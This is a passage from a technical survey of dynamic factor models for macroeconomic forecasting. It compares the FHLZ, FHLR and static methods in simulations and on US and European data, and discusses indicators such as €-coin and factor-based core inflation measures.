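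Barigozzi and colleagues later derived the asymptotic distribution of the estimated shocks, loadings, common components and responses, which can be used to compute standard errors. They also found that the estimators converge at the same rates as principal components do in a static model, faster than the 2015 bound implies. These results require the additional assumptions that the series are exchangeable and that their immediate responses to the shocks are independent draws from one distribution. Using a consistent estimate of q does not change the asymptotic distribution.

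### Simulations against the static method

Forni and colleagues first simulated 500 panels of each size without a finite set of static factors. Each series responds to two shocks, and the effects fade geometrically at rates drawn between −0.8 and 0.8, separately for every series and shock. The idiosyncratic components are white noise with variance 1. They estimated the number of shocks or static factors for both methods, and FHLZ averaged over 30 orderings.

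The table shows how far the one-month-ahead forecasts were from the best possible forecast, which uses the true shocks and loadings. The error is the sum of squared differences divided by the sum of squares of the best forecast, so a forecast of zero for every series would have an error of 1.

| Series n | Observations T | FHLZ | Static method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0.97 | 1.90 |
| 240 | 60 | 0.70 | 1.24 |
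| 120 | 120 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 240 | 240 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 480 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 240 | 480 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

FHLZ had a smaller error than the static method at all 16 panel sizes, by 8% to 49% and typically by about a third. With 60 observations, the static method did worse than forecasting zero at every panel size, and FHLZ with 30 series was barely better than that. The static method in these comparisons did not use the target's own past values. Adding them made its forecasts worse, as expected when the idiosyncratic components are white noise.

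The difference is much smaller when one compares forecasts with actual outcomes. Under this design, the best forecast explains only about 13% of the variance of a typical series, because most of the variance comes from new shocks and idiosyncratic noise. Replacing the static method with FHLZ would therefore lower the mean squared forecast error of the series themselves by roughly 11% in the smallest panel and 3% in the largest.

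The static method is inconsistent in this design, but its errors fell as the panels grew. Bai and Ng's criterion selected about two static factors in the smallest panels and four in the largest, which was enough for a fair approximation.

In the second set of simulations the static model was correct, with 2 to 6 shocks, 4 to 12 static factors, 120 series and 240 observations. FHLZ forecast better than the static method in six of nine designs. With four shocks and six static factors, for example, its error was 0.44, compared with 0.61 for the static method. The static method forecast better in the other three designs, which all had two shocks and at least six static factors.

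Part of FHLZ's success here comes from the difficulty of choosing r, the number of static factors, which the criterion underestimated on average. When Forni and colleagues supplied the true r, a static-factor method estimated the responses to shocks at least as well as FHLZ in seven of the nine designs, but they did not repeat the forecasts this way. They drew all loadings from continuous distributions, so no block could contain series with exactly proportional loadings.

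The two-group panel is a counterexample to the authors' suggestion that FHLZ "may be uniformly competitive", and the evidence from real data is mixed. Giovannelli (2018), in *Dynamic factor model with infinite-dimensional factor space*, reports that on monthly US data FHLZ was best for inflation over the full sample but did worse than both FHLR and the static method for industrial production.

### Regressing on lagged static factors

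Gersing takes a simpler route in a paper first circulated in 2024 and revised in June 2026. The estimator keeps a finite number of static factors but lets each series respond to their lags:

χᵢₜ = βᵢ₀Fₜ + βᵢ₁Fₜ₋₁ + … + βᵢₚFₜ₋ₚ,

where Fₜ contains the r static factors. One computes the first r ordinary principal components of the panel and regresses each series on them and their p lags. The fitted value estimates the common component χ. A regression on the current components alone estimates the static common component C, and the difference between the two fitted values estimates the weak common component.

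The user has to choose r and p, but doesn't need a spectral density, a bandwidth or the number of common shocks. For the European panels, Gersing chose r by the method of Alessi, Barigozzi and Capasso, and chose p separately for each series using Jan Groen and George Kapetanios's version of BIC for regressions on estimated factors, which has a stricter penalty.

A finite p is usually an approximation. Suppose the common component of series 1 is χ₁ₜ = uₜ, and that of every other series is fₜ = uₜ − 0.5uₜ₋₁. Then fₜ is the only static factor. It leaves 20% of the variance of χ₁ₜ unexplained, and adding two of its lags reduces this to 1.2%. If the coefficient is 0.95 instead of 0.5, as can happen when series are differenced needlessly, two lags still leave 21% unexplained, and one needs many more.

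Gersing proves that the errors in the estimated χ, C and weak component shrink at the rate of the larger of 1/√n and 1/√T. The estimates are asymptotically normal if √n/T and √T/n also both go to zero. These results allow the variance of the idiosyncratic components to change over time. Bai and Ng's earlier theory for regressions on estimated factors assumed that the factors are independent of the static idiosyncratic component. A weak common component violates this assumption.

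The theorem assumes that the covariance matrix of the factors and their p lags is invertible, which is more restrictive than it looks. In the usual case where r exceeds q, the static factors follow a finite autoregression driven by only q shocks, so some combination of its r equations contains no shock. That combination is an exact linear relation between the current factors and their lags, which makes the covariance matrix singular once p is at least the order of the autoregression. For example, if the static factors are uₜ and uₜ₋₁, their first lags are uₜ₋₁ and uₜ₋₂, so uₜ₋₁ appears twice. The fitted values may still be good, since only the separate coefficients are undetermined, but the theorem does not cover this case.

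In simulations with ten lagging series, the estimator had a smaller error than dynamic principal components. The regression used the correct values r = 1 and p = 1, which helped it. Gersing also checked how often the 95% confidence intervals for series 1 contained the true value.

| Series n | Observations T | Common component | Weak component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 80–87% | 66–72% |
| 120 | 240 | 88–95% | 90–95% |
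| 240 | 480 | 92–94% | 93–95% |

The ranges cover four designs with different correlation among the idiosyncratic components. The intervals are clearly too narrow in the smallest panel. They describe uncertainty about the common component within the sample, not about a forecast.

### What the theory leaves open about forecasts

The 2015 FHLZ theorems concern shocks and responses, but they nearly give a result for forecasts. With a fixed number of past shocks, the estimated forecast converges because each of its terms does, and the omitted terms are small because the responses decay geometrically. The limit is the projection of the future common component on all past common shocks. The FHLR forecast converges to the projection on the current static factors, which equals the FHLZ limit only under FHLR's stronger assumptions. No theorem establishes that FHLZ has a smaller forecast error than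 FHLR or the static method in a panel of realistic size.

Because the regression uses only present and past factors, Gersing's theory covers the common component in month T, but it does not cover month T + 1. The paper contains no forecasting experiment. A forecaster could fit an autoregression to the factors and insert their predicted values into the equation for χ, or regress next month's value of a series directly on the current factors and their lags. Stock and Watson's static method already allows such lags, so the direct forecast would have a new justification but a familiar form.

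The next table compares three methods of forecasting next month's common component, using panels from earlier sections. It gives each method's forecast error variance when n is large and the covariances are known, excluding the unavoidable part due to next month's shock.

| Panel | FHLR | FHLZ, averaged over orderings | Direct regression on factors and lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging series in the two-group panel | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
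| One series responds two months late, all others at once | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shocks fade at a different rate in each series | depends on r | 0 | depends on r and p |

In the second row, FHLZ and the lagged regression succeed because they also use last month's observations.

Both newer methods fail in the earlier panel, where series 1 loads uₜ and every other series loads uₜ − 3uₜ₋₁. Gersing refers to spectral methods for this case, including the one that Barigozzi and colleagues study. But that method uses the FHLZ blocks, and all the series in any block without series 1 would have the same common component. The original two-sided estimator can still recover past shocks from later observations, but the newest shock appears separately from the previous one only in series 1, which also contains its own noise.

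## From the common component to a forecast or an indicator

The methods described so far estimate and forecast the common component χ. Forecasting next month's industrial production also requires a forecast of the idiosyncratic component ξ, because the published figure contains both. Some users instead want χ itself, as a measure of growth or inflation that leaves out noise specific to one series. Their problem is different because they never observe χ.

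### Adding a forecast of the idiosyncratic component

A forecaster can predict χ and ξ separately and add the two forecasts, as Giovannelli does for the FHLZ forecast. If the components are known, the variance of the total forecast error is the sum of the two error variances, because χ and ξ are uncorrelated.

Take a series with variance 1, half of it from χ, and suppose the panel predicts 60% of the variance of next month's χ. If ξ is white noise, the forecast error variance is

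0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.70,

or 70% of the variance of the series. Even a perfect forecast of χ would leave an error variance of 0.5.

The series' own past contains part of this information. If χ follows a first-order autoregression, its coefficient must be √0.6 ≈ 0.77 for 60% of its variance to be predictable. A forecaster who sees only this series cannot separate χ from ξ, and the best linear forecast from its past has an error variance of 0.82. Using the panel therefore gives a relative MSFE of 0.70/0.82, or about 0.86.

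If ξ is persistent, forecasting it too reduces the error. For example, if ξ follows an autoregression with coefficient 0.5, its own past predicts 25% of its variance, and the total error variance falls from 0.70 to 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575. In practice the forecaster fits this autoregression to x − χ̂, so errors in estimating χ carry over into the forecast of ξ.

A univariate model is usually enough for ξ because the idiosyncratic components of different series are only weakly correlated. Adding all the other series to the equation would mean estimating hundreds of coefficients, most of them close to zero. But weak correlation across the panel as a whole doesn't rule out a strong link between two particular series. Suppose the local part of housing starts follows the local part of building permits a month later:

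ξ₂ₜ = 0.8ξ₁,ₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where ξ₁ and e are unrelated white noise with variances 1 and 0.36. On its own, ξ₂ is white noise with variance 1, so its past is useless. With last month's permits, the error variance falls to 0.36. A forecaster who cares about one target should therefore look for a few closely related series and add their lags to the equation for ξ.

### Regressing the target on the factors

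One can also skip the separate forecasts and regress the target directly on the estimated factors and its own past values, as in the static method. Giovannelli uses the same form of equation for FHLR, with generalized principal components as the factors.

In simple cases the two approaches give the same forecast. With coefficients of 0.77 for χ and 0.5 for ξ, the sum of the separate forecasts is

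0.77χₜ + 0.5ξₜ = 0.27χₜ + 0.5xₜ,

which is a regression on one factor and the current value of the series. If ξ depends on its last two values, the equivalent regression needs last month's factor as well as last month's x. Forecasters often add lags of the target without lags of the factors, and the coefficients are then a compromise between predicting χ and predicting ξ.

The direct regression fits its coefficients to the target series and needs no estimate of ξ. But it has to estimate all the coefficients from that one series, whereas the factor model derives the forecast of χ from the covariances of the whole panel.

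With either approach, including the target's own past may not improve the forecast. Giovannelli compared specifications of the static method on US data from 1960 to 1985, forecasting industrial production and consumer prices 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Adding lags of the target to the factors made the forecasts slightly worse on average, and adding lags of both the target and the factors gave very poor results. The estimation windows had only 120 months, so each extra coefficient added considerable estimation error. The past of ξ also helps mainly in the first few months, which matter little for a forecast of growth over a year or two.

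### From growth rates to levels

Forecasters usually estimate the model on standardized growth rates, so they have to reverse these transformations. They multiply each forecast by the standard deviation of the series and add back its mean. If the series is the monthly change in the logarithm of industrial production, they then add up the forecasts:

forecast of log IP at T + h = log IP at T + forecast growth in months T + 1 to T + h.

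Suppose monthly growth has a mean of 0.2% and a standard deviation of 0.7%, and the standardized forecasts for the next three months are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The growth forecasts are then 0.55%, 0.41% and 0.27%. They add up to 1.23%, which is the forecast log change in the level over the three months. For consumer prices, Giovannelli models the monthly change in twelve-month inflation, so adding the forecast changes to today's inflation rate gives a forecast of future inflation.

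Cumulating also adds up the errors. If the estimated mean is too high by 0.05 percentage points a month, the forecast level is 0.6% too high after a year. White noise in growth rates permanently affects the level, but it partly averages out over several months, whereas persistent movements reinforce each other. In the example where an autoregressive χ and a white-noise ξ have equal monthly variances, the common component accounts for about 84% of the variance of twelve-month growth. A factor model can therefore be more useful for forecasting growth over a year than the common component's share of monthly variance suggests.

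Stock and Watson avoid the cumulation by regressing total growth over the next h months directly on the factors. Giovannelli tried both versions of the static method and found no significant difference.

### Prediction intervals

An interval for the observed series must allow for errors in forecasting both components. With normally distributed errors and known coefficients, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the forecast. In the first example, this is ±0.74 for χ and ±1.38 for the observed series. Estimation error would widen both intervals.

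A fixed width is unsuitable for daily stock returns because markets go through calm and turbulent periods. Barigozzi and Hallin therefore forecast each stock's volatility, the typical size of its surprises, and use it to set the width. Their method applies the generalized dynamic factor model twice.

1. Fit the model to the panel of returns by the FHLZ method, and add each stock's common and idiosyncratic shocks for the day to get that day's surprise.
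2. Take the logarithm of the squared surprise as a rough measure of volatility, and fit a second factor model to the panel of these measures. Volatility is then the product of a market-wide part and a part specific to the stock, since the logarithm turns a product into a sum.
3. Forecast tomorrow's volatility, and combine it with the empirical quantiles of past surprises to get the limits around the return forecast.

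For example, suppose 5% of a stock's past surprises were below −1.7 times the predicted volatility and 5% were above 1.5 times it. If tomorrow's predicted volatility is 2% and the predicted return is zero, the 90% interval runs from −3.4% to 3.0%. If the predicted volatility were 1%, the interval would be half as wide. The quantiles come from the data, so the method doesn't assume a normal distribution and the interval doesn't have to be symmetric.

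The usual test of such intervals is their coverage, the share of days on which the return falls inside. Over 250 trading days, a 90% interval should miss about 25 times, and the misses should not cluster in turbulent periods. Barigozzi and Hallin examined coverage for the stocks in the S&P 100 index from 2006 to 2013 and found their intervals superior to those from GARCH models, which predict a stock's variance from its own past surprises and variances. During the financial crisis in this period, volatility rose for most stocks together, so information from other stocks was probably more useful than usual. The result is for one-day-ahead intervals for returns and provides little evidence about intervals for monthly economic data.

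### The index of 2000

An indicator uses the panel to remove local noise from a series or a group of series. To build a quarterly index for ten countries of the European monetary union, Forni and colleagues first estimated the common components and then used them to classify the series. The traditional approach, developed at the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, relies on judgment to date turning points and choose the series that move with the cycle, then averages those series.

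The selection of variables started with a core of real economic series, for which three dynamic principal components explained half the variance. Another variable could be added only if it did not lower this share. Financial, monetary and price variables all failed this test, as did the female unemployment rate, but the male rate passed.

They then used the spectral density matrix to compare the timing of each common component with that of European gross domestic product (GDP). They reversed the signs of components that moved against GDP in the long run, such as unemployment. For cycles of eight years, a component was leading if it was more than a month ahead of GDP, lagging if it was more than a month behind, and coincident otherwise. To build the coincident index, they averaged the coincident components, weighted by the size of each country's economy, and cumulated the result into a level.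 The turning points are the local maxima and minima of this index.

According to the index, a recession began in the first quarter of 1990 and an expansion in the first quarter of 1994, with a brief downturn between early 1995 and the second quarter of 1996. Finnish GDP led the rest of the area, which Forni and colleagues attributed to Finland's unusual recession in the early 1990s. German GDP did not lead, although many economists believed it did.

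Forni and colleagues note that a series can lead the cycle without helping to predict it. The leading index's forecasting ability therefore requires a separate test.

### EuroCOIN and New Eurocoin

The Bank of Italy and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, turned this research into an indicator for the euro area, which CEPR published every month from 2002. In *EuroCOIN*, Lippi, Reichlin and colleagues describe the indicator, which they estimated from 951 series. Its target was the common component of GDP growth without short-run fluctuations, and it used the generalized principal components of the FHLR forecast to avoid a two-sided filter.

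In *New Eurocoin*, Altissimo, Cristadoro and colleagues (2008) noted that the generalized principal components still contained many short-run movements, which caused false signals of turning points. They also noted that there was no way to measure the indicator's accuracy, because the common component of GDP growth is unobserved.

They therefore chose a new target, GDP growth itself without cycles of a year or less. In monthly terms, let yₜ be the growth of GDP in the three months ending in month t over the three months before. The target is a two-sided filter of y with weight 1/6 on the current month and

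sin(kπ/6)/(kπ)

on the months k before and k after. The weights are positive up to five months away, then alternate in sign and fade slowly. This smoothed series accounts for about 70% of the variance of GDP growth.

The filter can't be applied at the end of the sample, so Altissimo and colleagues estimate its result from other series. They split each common component into movements slower and faster than a one-year cycle. Integrating the estimated spectral density matrix of the common components over frequencies from −π/6 to π/6 gives the covariance matrix of the slow part. They then choose weights on the series to maximize the ratio

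variance of the slow common part / total variance.

FHLR's ratio compares common with idiosyncratic variance, so it counts fast common movements as useful, whereas the new ratio counts them as noise. Altissimo and colleagues call the sums obtained with the new ratio smooth factors.

The indicator is the projection of the target on six smooth factors. As with FHLR, the required covariances can be estimated without the latest value of the target. The factors describe monthly changes, so each enters as a weighted sum of its latest five monthly values, with weights 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, which converts monthly growth into growth between three-month totals. The panel has 145 series, including surveys and share prices that tend to lead GDP. These leading series partly replace the future GDP figures that the two-sided filter would use.

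### Series published late

The series in a forecaster's panel rarely all end in the same month. Altissimo and colleagues compute their indicator for the previous month around the 20th of each month, when surveys and financial data for that previous month are already available. Car registrations and industrial orders end a month earlier, and industrial production ends two or three months earlier. GDP is delayed by one to three months. Cutting the panel at the last month for which every series is available would discard the most recent surveys.

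One approach is to shift every late series forward in time. If series i arrives kᵢ months late, its value for month t is replaced with its value for month t − kᵢ, so all series end in the same month. The generalized dynamic factor model is well suited to this because the shift changes only the lags with which the series loads the common shocks and leaves the number of shocks unchanged.

The shift can still lose information when the forecast uses only one date of the shifted panel. If the lagging series in the two-group panel arrive a month late, the latest row of the shifted panel contains u_T and u_T₋₂. The current common component of the lagging series is u_T₋₁, which is missing from that row. Last month's leading series contain it, so adding last month's row solves the problem. The five-month sums in New Eurocoin also use earlier rows, but with fixed weights.

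Another solution is to fill the gaps with forecasts. *€-coin and the growth outlook for the euro area* (Visco, 2007) reports that the published indicator did this for series that were not yet available. The Bank of Italy also used such forecasts to measure the effect of new data during the financial turmoil of August 2007. Its researchers recomputed the August figure with forecasts in place of that month's survey and financial data, and found that the actual data had lowered the estimate only slightly.

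If the model has an explicit autoregression for the factors, the forecaster can use the Kalman filter instead. The filter updates the estimated factors with whatever observations exist for each month, giving no weight to the missing ones. It handles irregular delays well but requires the forecaster to specify the dynamics of the factors.

### How well New Eurocoin tracked growth

The new target becomes observable with a delay. In simulations by Altissimo and colleagues, the two-sided filter's average squared error was 45% of the target's variance at the end of the sample, given the usual delay in GDP data, and 0.8% a year before the end. They could therefore compare each month's estimate with a nearly exact value of the target computed from later data.

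The table gives the results for November 1998 to June 2004. The two-sided filter uses GDP alone and replaces missing values with its average. The third method projects the target on twelve ordinary principal components.

| Estimate | Correct direction of monthly change | Squared error / variance of target | Squared revision after a month / variance of target | Correct turning-point signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
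| New Eurocoin | 88% | 0.13 | 0.005 | 6 of 8 |
| Two-sided filter | 63% | 0.32 | 0.061 | 1 of 4 |
| Ordinary principal components | 62% | 0.21 | 0.116 | 6 of 20 |

New Eurocoin and ordinary principal components both signalled all six turning points in the target, but New Eurocoin gave two false alarms and principal components gave fourteen. The main gain from smooth factors is therefore a steadier signal. Altissimo and colleagues attribute the difference between 0.13 and 0.21 to the particular sample, because they expected both methods to track the level equally well.

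The test was somewhat easier than real use. It relied on revised data because the original figures were unavailable for most series. Altissimo and colleagues also used information from the test period when they selected the 145 series from a much larger set, partly for their correlation with GDP growth, and when they chose the number of smooth factors on the whole sample. The test also included only six turning points.

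The Bank of Italy launched the new version in September 2007 under the name €-coin. Visco, then the bank's deputy director general, cited 2004, when business surveys suggested a recovery that did not happen. €-coin would have suggested weaker growth, but this was a retrospective estimate because the new method did not exist in 2004.

During the pandemic, euro-area GDP fell by about 11% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by about 12% in the third. When €-coin's own filter is applied to these figures, smoothed growth is lowest in March or April and slightly positive by August. In a Banca d'Italia (2021) release, however, €-coin was −0.34 in April, fell to −1.59 in August and returned above zero only in October. The indicator was therefore several months late and missed most of the decline. Covariances estimated from ordinary business cycles are a poor guide to a shutdown that lasts a few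 months.

€-coin is still in use, and Eurostat (2026) includes it in its monthly overview of the economy. The indicator, expressed as quarterly growth in percent, fell from 0.84 in August 2026 to 0.38 in September, according to Banca d'Italia's *€-coin è diminuito in settembre 2026* (2026). Banca d'Italia's *€-coin è sceso in novembre* (2026) reports a rise to 0.51 in October and a fall to 0.36 in November. A fall, a rise and another fall in three successive months are hard to reconcile with a target that excludes cycles of a year or less, so part of this movement is probably estimation error. A single month's change therefore needs careful interpretation.

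The original EuroCOIN ended when €-coin replaced it, and the index of 2000 was a research exercise.

### Core inflation

Central banks want to know whether a change in inflation will last. A bad harvest can raise food prices for a few months, but monetary policy works too slowly to offset the rise. Measures of core inflation are meant to remove such effects. The most common one excludes food and energy prices, so it loses any information they contain about lasting changes in inflation and keeps the temporary changes in all other prices.

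Cristadoro, Forni and colleagues (2005), in *A Core Inflation Indicator for the Euro Area*, used the factor model to build an indicator that removes both the idiosyncratic part of inflation and its short-run fluctuations. Hahn (2002), in *Core Inflation in the Euro Area*, describes two steps: computing generalized principal components, as in the FHLR forecast, and then projecting the slow-moving common part of inflation on them.

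The usual twelve-month inflation rate also smooths monthly price changes, but it averages the latest twelve, so its information is on average five and a half months old. Cristadoro and colleagues use the other series in the panel to smooth inflation without this delay.

Hahn tested how much the result depends on the choice of data. The original version used about 450 series, mostly from the six largest euro-area countries. Hahn used 181 series for the area as a whole, including 86 detailed price indices, and obtained similar results. Headline inflation fell more than the underlying trend in 1999 and rose more than it in 2000 and 2001.

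Morana (2023) links the 2005 article to a measure called the Persistent and Common Component of Inflation, and reports that the European Central Bank and other central banks still use measures of this kind in their internal assessments. They consult several at once because the trend can't be observed directly and any one measure could be wrong about it.

### Scoring an unobserved target

The common component is unobserved, so any claim that an indicator measures it well is open to reasonable doubt. Researchers have used several substitutes for a direct test.

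New Eurocoin redefines the target as smoothed GDP growth, so its estimates can be scored against actual data after about a year. But this target is not a common component, because it includes the slow part of GDP's idiosyncratic component. The difference matters little for an aggregate such as GDP, whose idiosyncratic component is probably small, but it would matter more for a single industry or price.

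One can also test whether the indicator predicts something observable. Cristadoro and colleagues report that their measure forecasts inflation better than other commonly used predictors. Altissimo and colleagues found that New Eurocoin estimated the current quarter's GDP growth with a root mean squared error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.29 for an autoregression. For year-on-year growth one quarter ahead, the errors were 0.13 and 0.17, but the difference was not statistically significant in a sample of fewer than 30 quarters.

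For forecasts of χ, this kind of test has a good justification. Let f be a forecast made this month. If next month's ξ is uncorrelated with everything known today, then

average of (x − f)² = average of (χ − f)² + variance of ξ.

The last term is the same for every forecast, so the forecast that comes closest to the observed series on average is also closest to the common component. But differences between forecasts are harder to detect in the observed series. If two forecasts of χ have error variances of 0.20 and 0.25 and ξ has variance 0.5, their error variances for the observed series are 0.70 and 0.75. The difference shrinks from 25% to 7%, so a much longer record is needed to establish which forecast is better.

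The argument fails if ξ is persistent, because a forecast that mistakenly includes some of today's ξ will look more accurate by helping to predict tomorrow's. It also fails for estimates of the current month that use the series itself, because the observed series would count as a perfect estimate even though it still contains all the noise.

Small revisions and agreement between data sets are weaker evidence. An indicator that always equals the average growth rate would hardly need revising but would be useless. Hahn's replication shows that the core inflation measure does not depend on one data set, but two estimates from the same method can share a bias. Simulations avoid these problems because the researcher knows χ, though their results depend on how closely the simulated panel resembles real data.

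## How accurate the forecasts have been

Researchers test a forecasting method on past data by estimating it on the observations up to some month, making a forecast, then moving ahead a month and repeating. They usually report the relative mean squared forecast error (MSFE), which is the method's MSFE divided by that of a benchmark. In the macroeconomic comparisons, the benchmark is an autoregression. Because the errors are squared, a relative MSFE of 0.90 means the method's typical error is only about 5% smaller than the benchmark's.

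### Industrial production and inflation in the United States

Giovannelli, Mario Forni, Marco Lippi and Stefano Soccorsi carried out the most detailed comparison of the three factor methods. They used 115 monthly US series from 1959 to August 2014 to forecast industrial production and consumer price inflation 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Each estimate used only the latest 120 months. They chose each method's settings using data up to January 1985 and tested the methods on later months. The data were revised figures, which differ from those available to forecasters at the time.

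On the early data, a bandwidth of 30 worked best for FHLZ and 40 for FHLR, roughly three and four times the square root of the window length. FHLR needs a bandwidth of about that size to forecast 24 months ahead. The FHLZ results are averages over 100 random orderings of the series.

The table gives the relative MSFE, averaged over the three horizons.

| Target and test period | FHLZ | FHLR | Static method |
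|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, to November 2007 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Inflation, to November 2007 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Industrial production, to August 2014 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Inflation, to August 2014 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

Until late 2007, FHLZ was the most accurate method for both targets. Its advantage was largest at short horizons. For industrial production six months ahead, its relative MSFE was 0.85, compared with 0.97 for FHLR and 1.05 for the static method. At 24 months, FHLR was slightly more accurate for both. Over the whole period, FHLR was the most accurate for industrial production, and no factor method improved on the autoregression by more than 1% for inflation.

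The static method's figures for industrial production somewhat overstate its accuracy. Calibration on the early data favoured six static factors, but Giovannelli and his co-authors base the comparison on five because five did better in the test period. With six factors, the averages are 1.19 up to 2007 and 1.02 for the whole period. A forecaster who had followed the calibration would therefore have done slightly worse with the static method than with an autoregression.

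They also tested whether the differences before the crisis could be due to chance, using a test by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano that compares the squared errors of two methods month by month. The table shows the p-values at 6, 12 and 24 months.

| First method against second | Industrial production | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| FHLZ against autoregression | 0.00, 0.00, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.02, 0.01 |
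| FHLR against autoregression | 0.44, 0.48, 0.25 | 0.53, 0.31, 0.17 |
| FHLZ against static method | 0.05, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.52 |
| FHLR against static method | 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.22, 0.02, 0.32 |
| FHLZ against FHLR | 0.10, 0.11, 0.56 | 0.08, 0.15, 0.60 |

The p-value exceeds 0.5 whenever the first method had the larger error, so the tests appear to be one-sided. Two-sided tests would double the small p-values. The evidence that FHLZ beat the autoregression is strong at most horizons, and the evidence that it beat the static method for industrial production is fair. The abstract's claim that FHLZ significantly outperforms FHLR is too strong, since no p-value in the last row is below 0.08.

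The reversal for industrial production comes from the last 81 months of the test, after November 2007. Adding those months changed the relative MSFE at twelve months from 0.90 to 0.94 for FHLZ, from 0.99 to 0.88 for FHLR, and from 1.10 to 0.86 for the static method. The relative MSFE for the whole period is an average of the values for the earlier and later months, weighted by the autoregression's squared errors. If half of the autoregression's total squared error fell in the later months, the values for those months alone were about 0.98 for FHLZ, 0.77 for FHLR and 0.62 for the static method.

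All three methods did worse at forecasting inflation when the later months were included. FHLR's relative MSFE at the twelve-month horizon rose from 0.94 to 1.15, so it must have been above 1.15 in the later months alone.

### The rest of the US panel

Giovannelli and his co-authors then forecast the other series with the settings they had chosen for industrial production and inflation. They left out 23 of the 115 series, including those on housing, because the autoregression beat all three factor methods for those series by at least 10% at one or more horizons. Removing a fifth of the panel on the basis of the results makes the factor methods look better than they were. The table shows the average relative MSFE twelve months ahead for the remaining 92 series over the whole test period.

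| Type of series | FHLZ | FHLR | Static method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Employment | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Inventories | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Prices | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Wages | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Interest rates | 0.98 | 1.14 | 1.52 |
| Money | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Exchange rates | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
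| Stock prices | 0.97 | 1.09 | 1.34 |

FHLR gave the most accurate forecasts for most real variables, and FHLZ did so for the nominal and financial ones. The largest gains were for unemployment, where FHLR and the static method reduced the squared error by more than a quarter. For interest rates and stock prices, the static method was much less accurate than an autoregression.

For a typical series, the gains are very small. The median relative MSFE of FHLZ was 0.99 at six months and 0.98 at the two longer horizons. FHLR's median fell from 1.04 at six months to 0.98 at 24, and the static method's was never below 1.07. Including the 23 missing series could raise FHLZ's six-month median to at most 1.02.

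FHLZ also made fewer bad forecasts. At 24 months, 5% of the series had a relative MSFE above 1.07 with FHLZ, above 1.21 with FHLR and above 1.63 with the static method. But FHLZ had fewer big successes. At six months, the best 5% of the series had a relative MSFE below 0.82 with FHLZ and below 0.64 with FHLR.

Part of this difference probably comes from how the methods treat the idiosyncratic component rather than the common component. FHLZ added a forecast of the idiosyncratic component from its own past, whereas the chosen versions of FHLR and the static method used only the current factors. For a series that has little in common with the panel, only FHLZ therefore comes close to an ordinary autoregression. Adding the target's own past might not have helped the other two methods, since it had made the static method slightly worse on the early data.

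### Do FHLR's restrictions help or hurt?

FHLR derives its forecast coefficients from the factor model, whereas the static method estimates them by regression. FHLR's extra structure improves forecasts if the model is right but can make them worse if it is wrong.

Boivin and Ng (2005), in *Understanding and Comparing Factor-Based Forecasts*, argued that imposing more structure on factor forecasts makes them less accurate in practice. They compared five factor forecasting methods and found little difference between them when the data followed a simple process with known dynamics. With more complicated dynamics, one method had smaller errors than the rest. It forecast the target directly, instead of forecasting its common and idiosyncratic components separately, and did not specify how the factors evolve. Boivin and Ng concluded that this method was less vulnerable to mistakes in specifying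 the model because it imposes fewer constraints and has fewer auxiliary parameters to estimate. For eight target variables, using 147 US series from 1959 to 1998, forecasts from static factors were generally more accurate than those from the dynamic method of Forni, Hallin, Lippi and Reichlin (FHLR).

Boivin and Ng compared complete procedures, which differ in several ways at once. D'Agostino and Giannone (2006), in *Comparing alternative predictors based on large-panel factor models*, nested the two methods in one framework to examine these differences separately. Also using US data, they found that weighting series by their idiosyncratic variance did not make forecasts significantly more accurate, and that FHLR's dynamic restrictions did not make them worse. The two methods performed about equally well, and their forecasts were so highly collinear that averaging them wouldn't help much.

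Their finding on the restrictions contradicts Boivin and Ng, but their finding on the weights is also unfavourable to FHLR, because better weights are the main argument for the method. According to Giovannelli, D'Agostino and Giannone did find differences within subperiods, with FHLR doing better during the Great Moderation, the calm period from the mid-1980s to 2007. Giovannelli's own comparison of FHLR with the static method also favours FHLR, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04.

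The evidence for FHLR is clearer in two European studies, both of which found it more accurate than the static method, according to Di Bonaventura and colleagues. Schumacher (2007) forecast German gross domestic product (GDP) from 124 quarterly series covering 1978 to early 2004, and Den Reijer (2005) forecast Dutch GDP from 370 quarterly series covering 1980 to 2002. These samples have only 105 and 92 quarters, compared with 480 months in Boivin and Ng's panel. In the 2003 simulations, FHLR's advantage tended to be larger in short samples, which could explain the clearer results. But it was also smaller in panels with many series, so this explanation fits the German panel better than the Dutch one.

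### Forecasts from first-release data

Statistical offices revise most economic figures, sometimes for years. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested the models on figures as first published. They re-estimated the models every month on the previous seven years of data and made one-month-ahead forecasts from February 2005 to June 2017. This is closer to real use than a test on revised data, but a forecaster in 2010 would have had revised figures for 2008, while these estimation windows contain only first releases.

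FHLR forecast industrial production more accurately than the static method did, but unemployment slightly less accurately (see the earlier table on choosing r). The next table gives the other two targets. Each range covers three ways of choosing the number of static factors, and the benchmark is an autoregression with four lags.

| Forecast | Core consumer prices | Purchasing managers' index |
|---|---|---|
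| Static, factors only | 1.03–1.16 | 2.17–2.76 |
| Static, factors and the target's own past | 1.00–1.12 | 0.95–0.99 |
| FHLR, common component only | 1.02–1.04 | 2.63–3.41 |
| FHLR, both components | 0.97–1.01 | 2.46–3.19 |

For consumer prices, no method beats the autoregression by more than 3%. FHLR's worst results in these comparisons are for the purchasing managers' index, a monthly survey of manufacturers, where its squared errors are two and a half to three and a half times those of the autoregression. The static method does almost as badly without the index's past values, but beats the autoregression when they are included.

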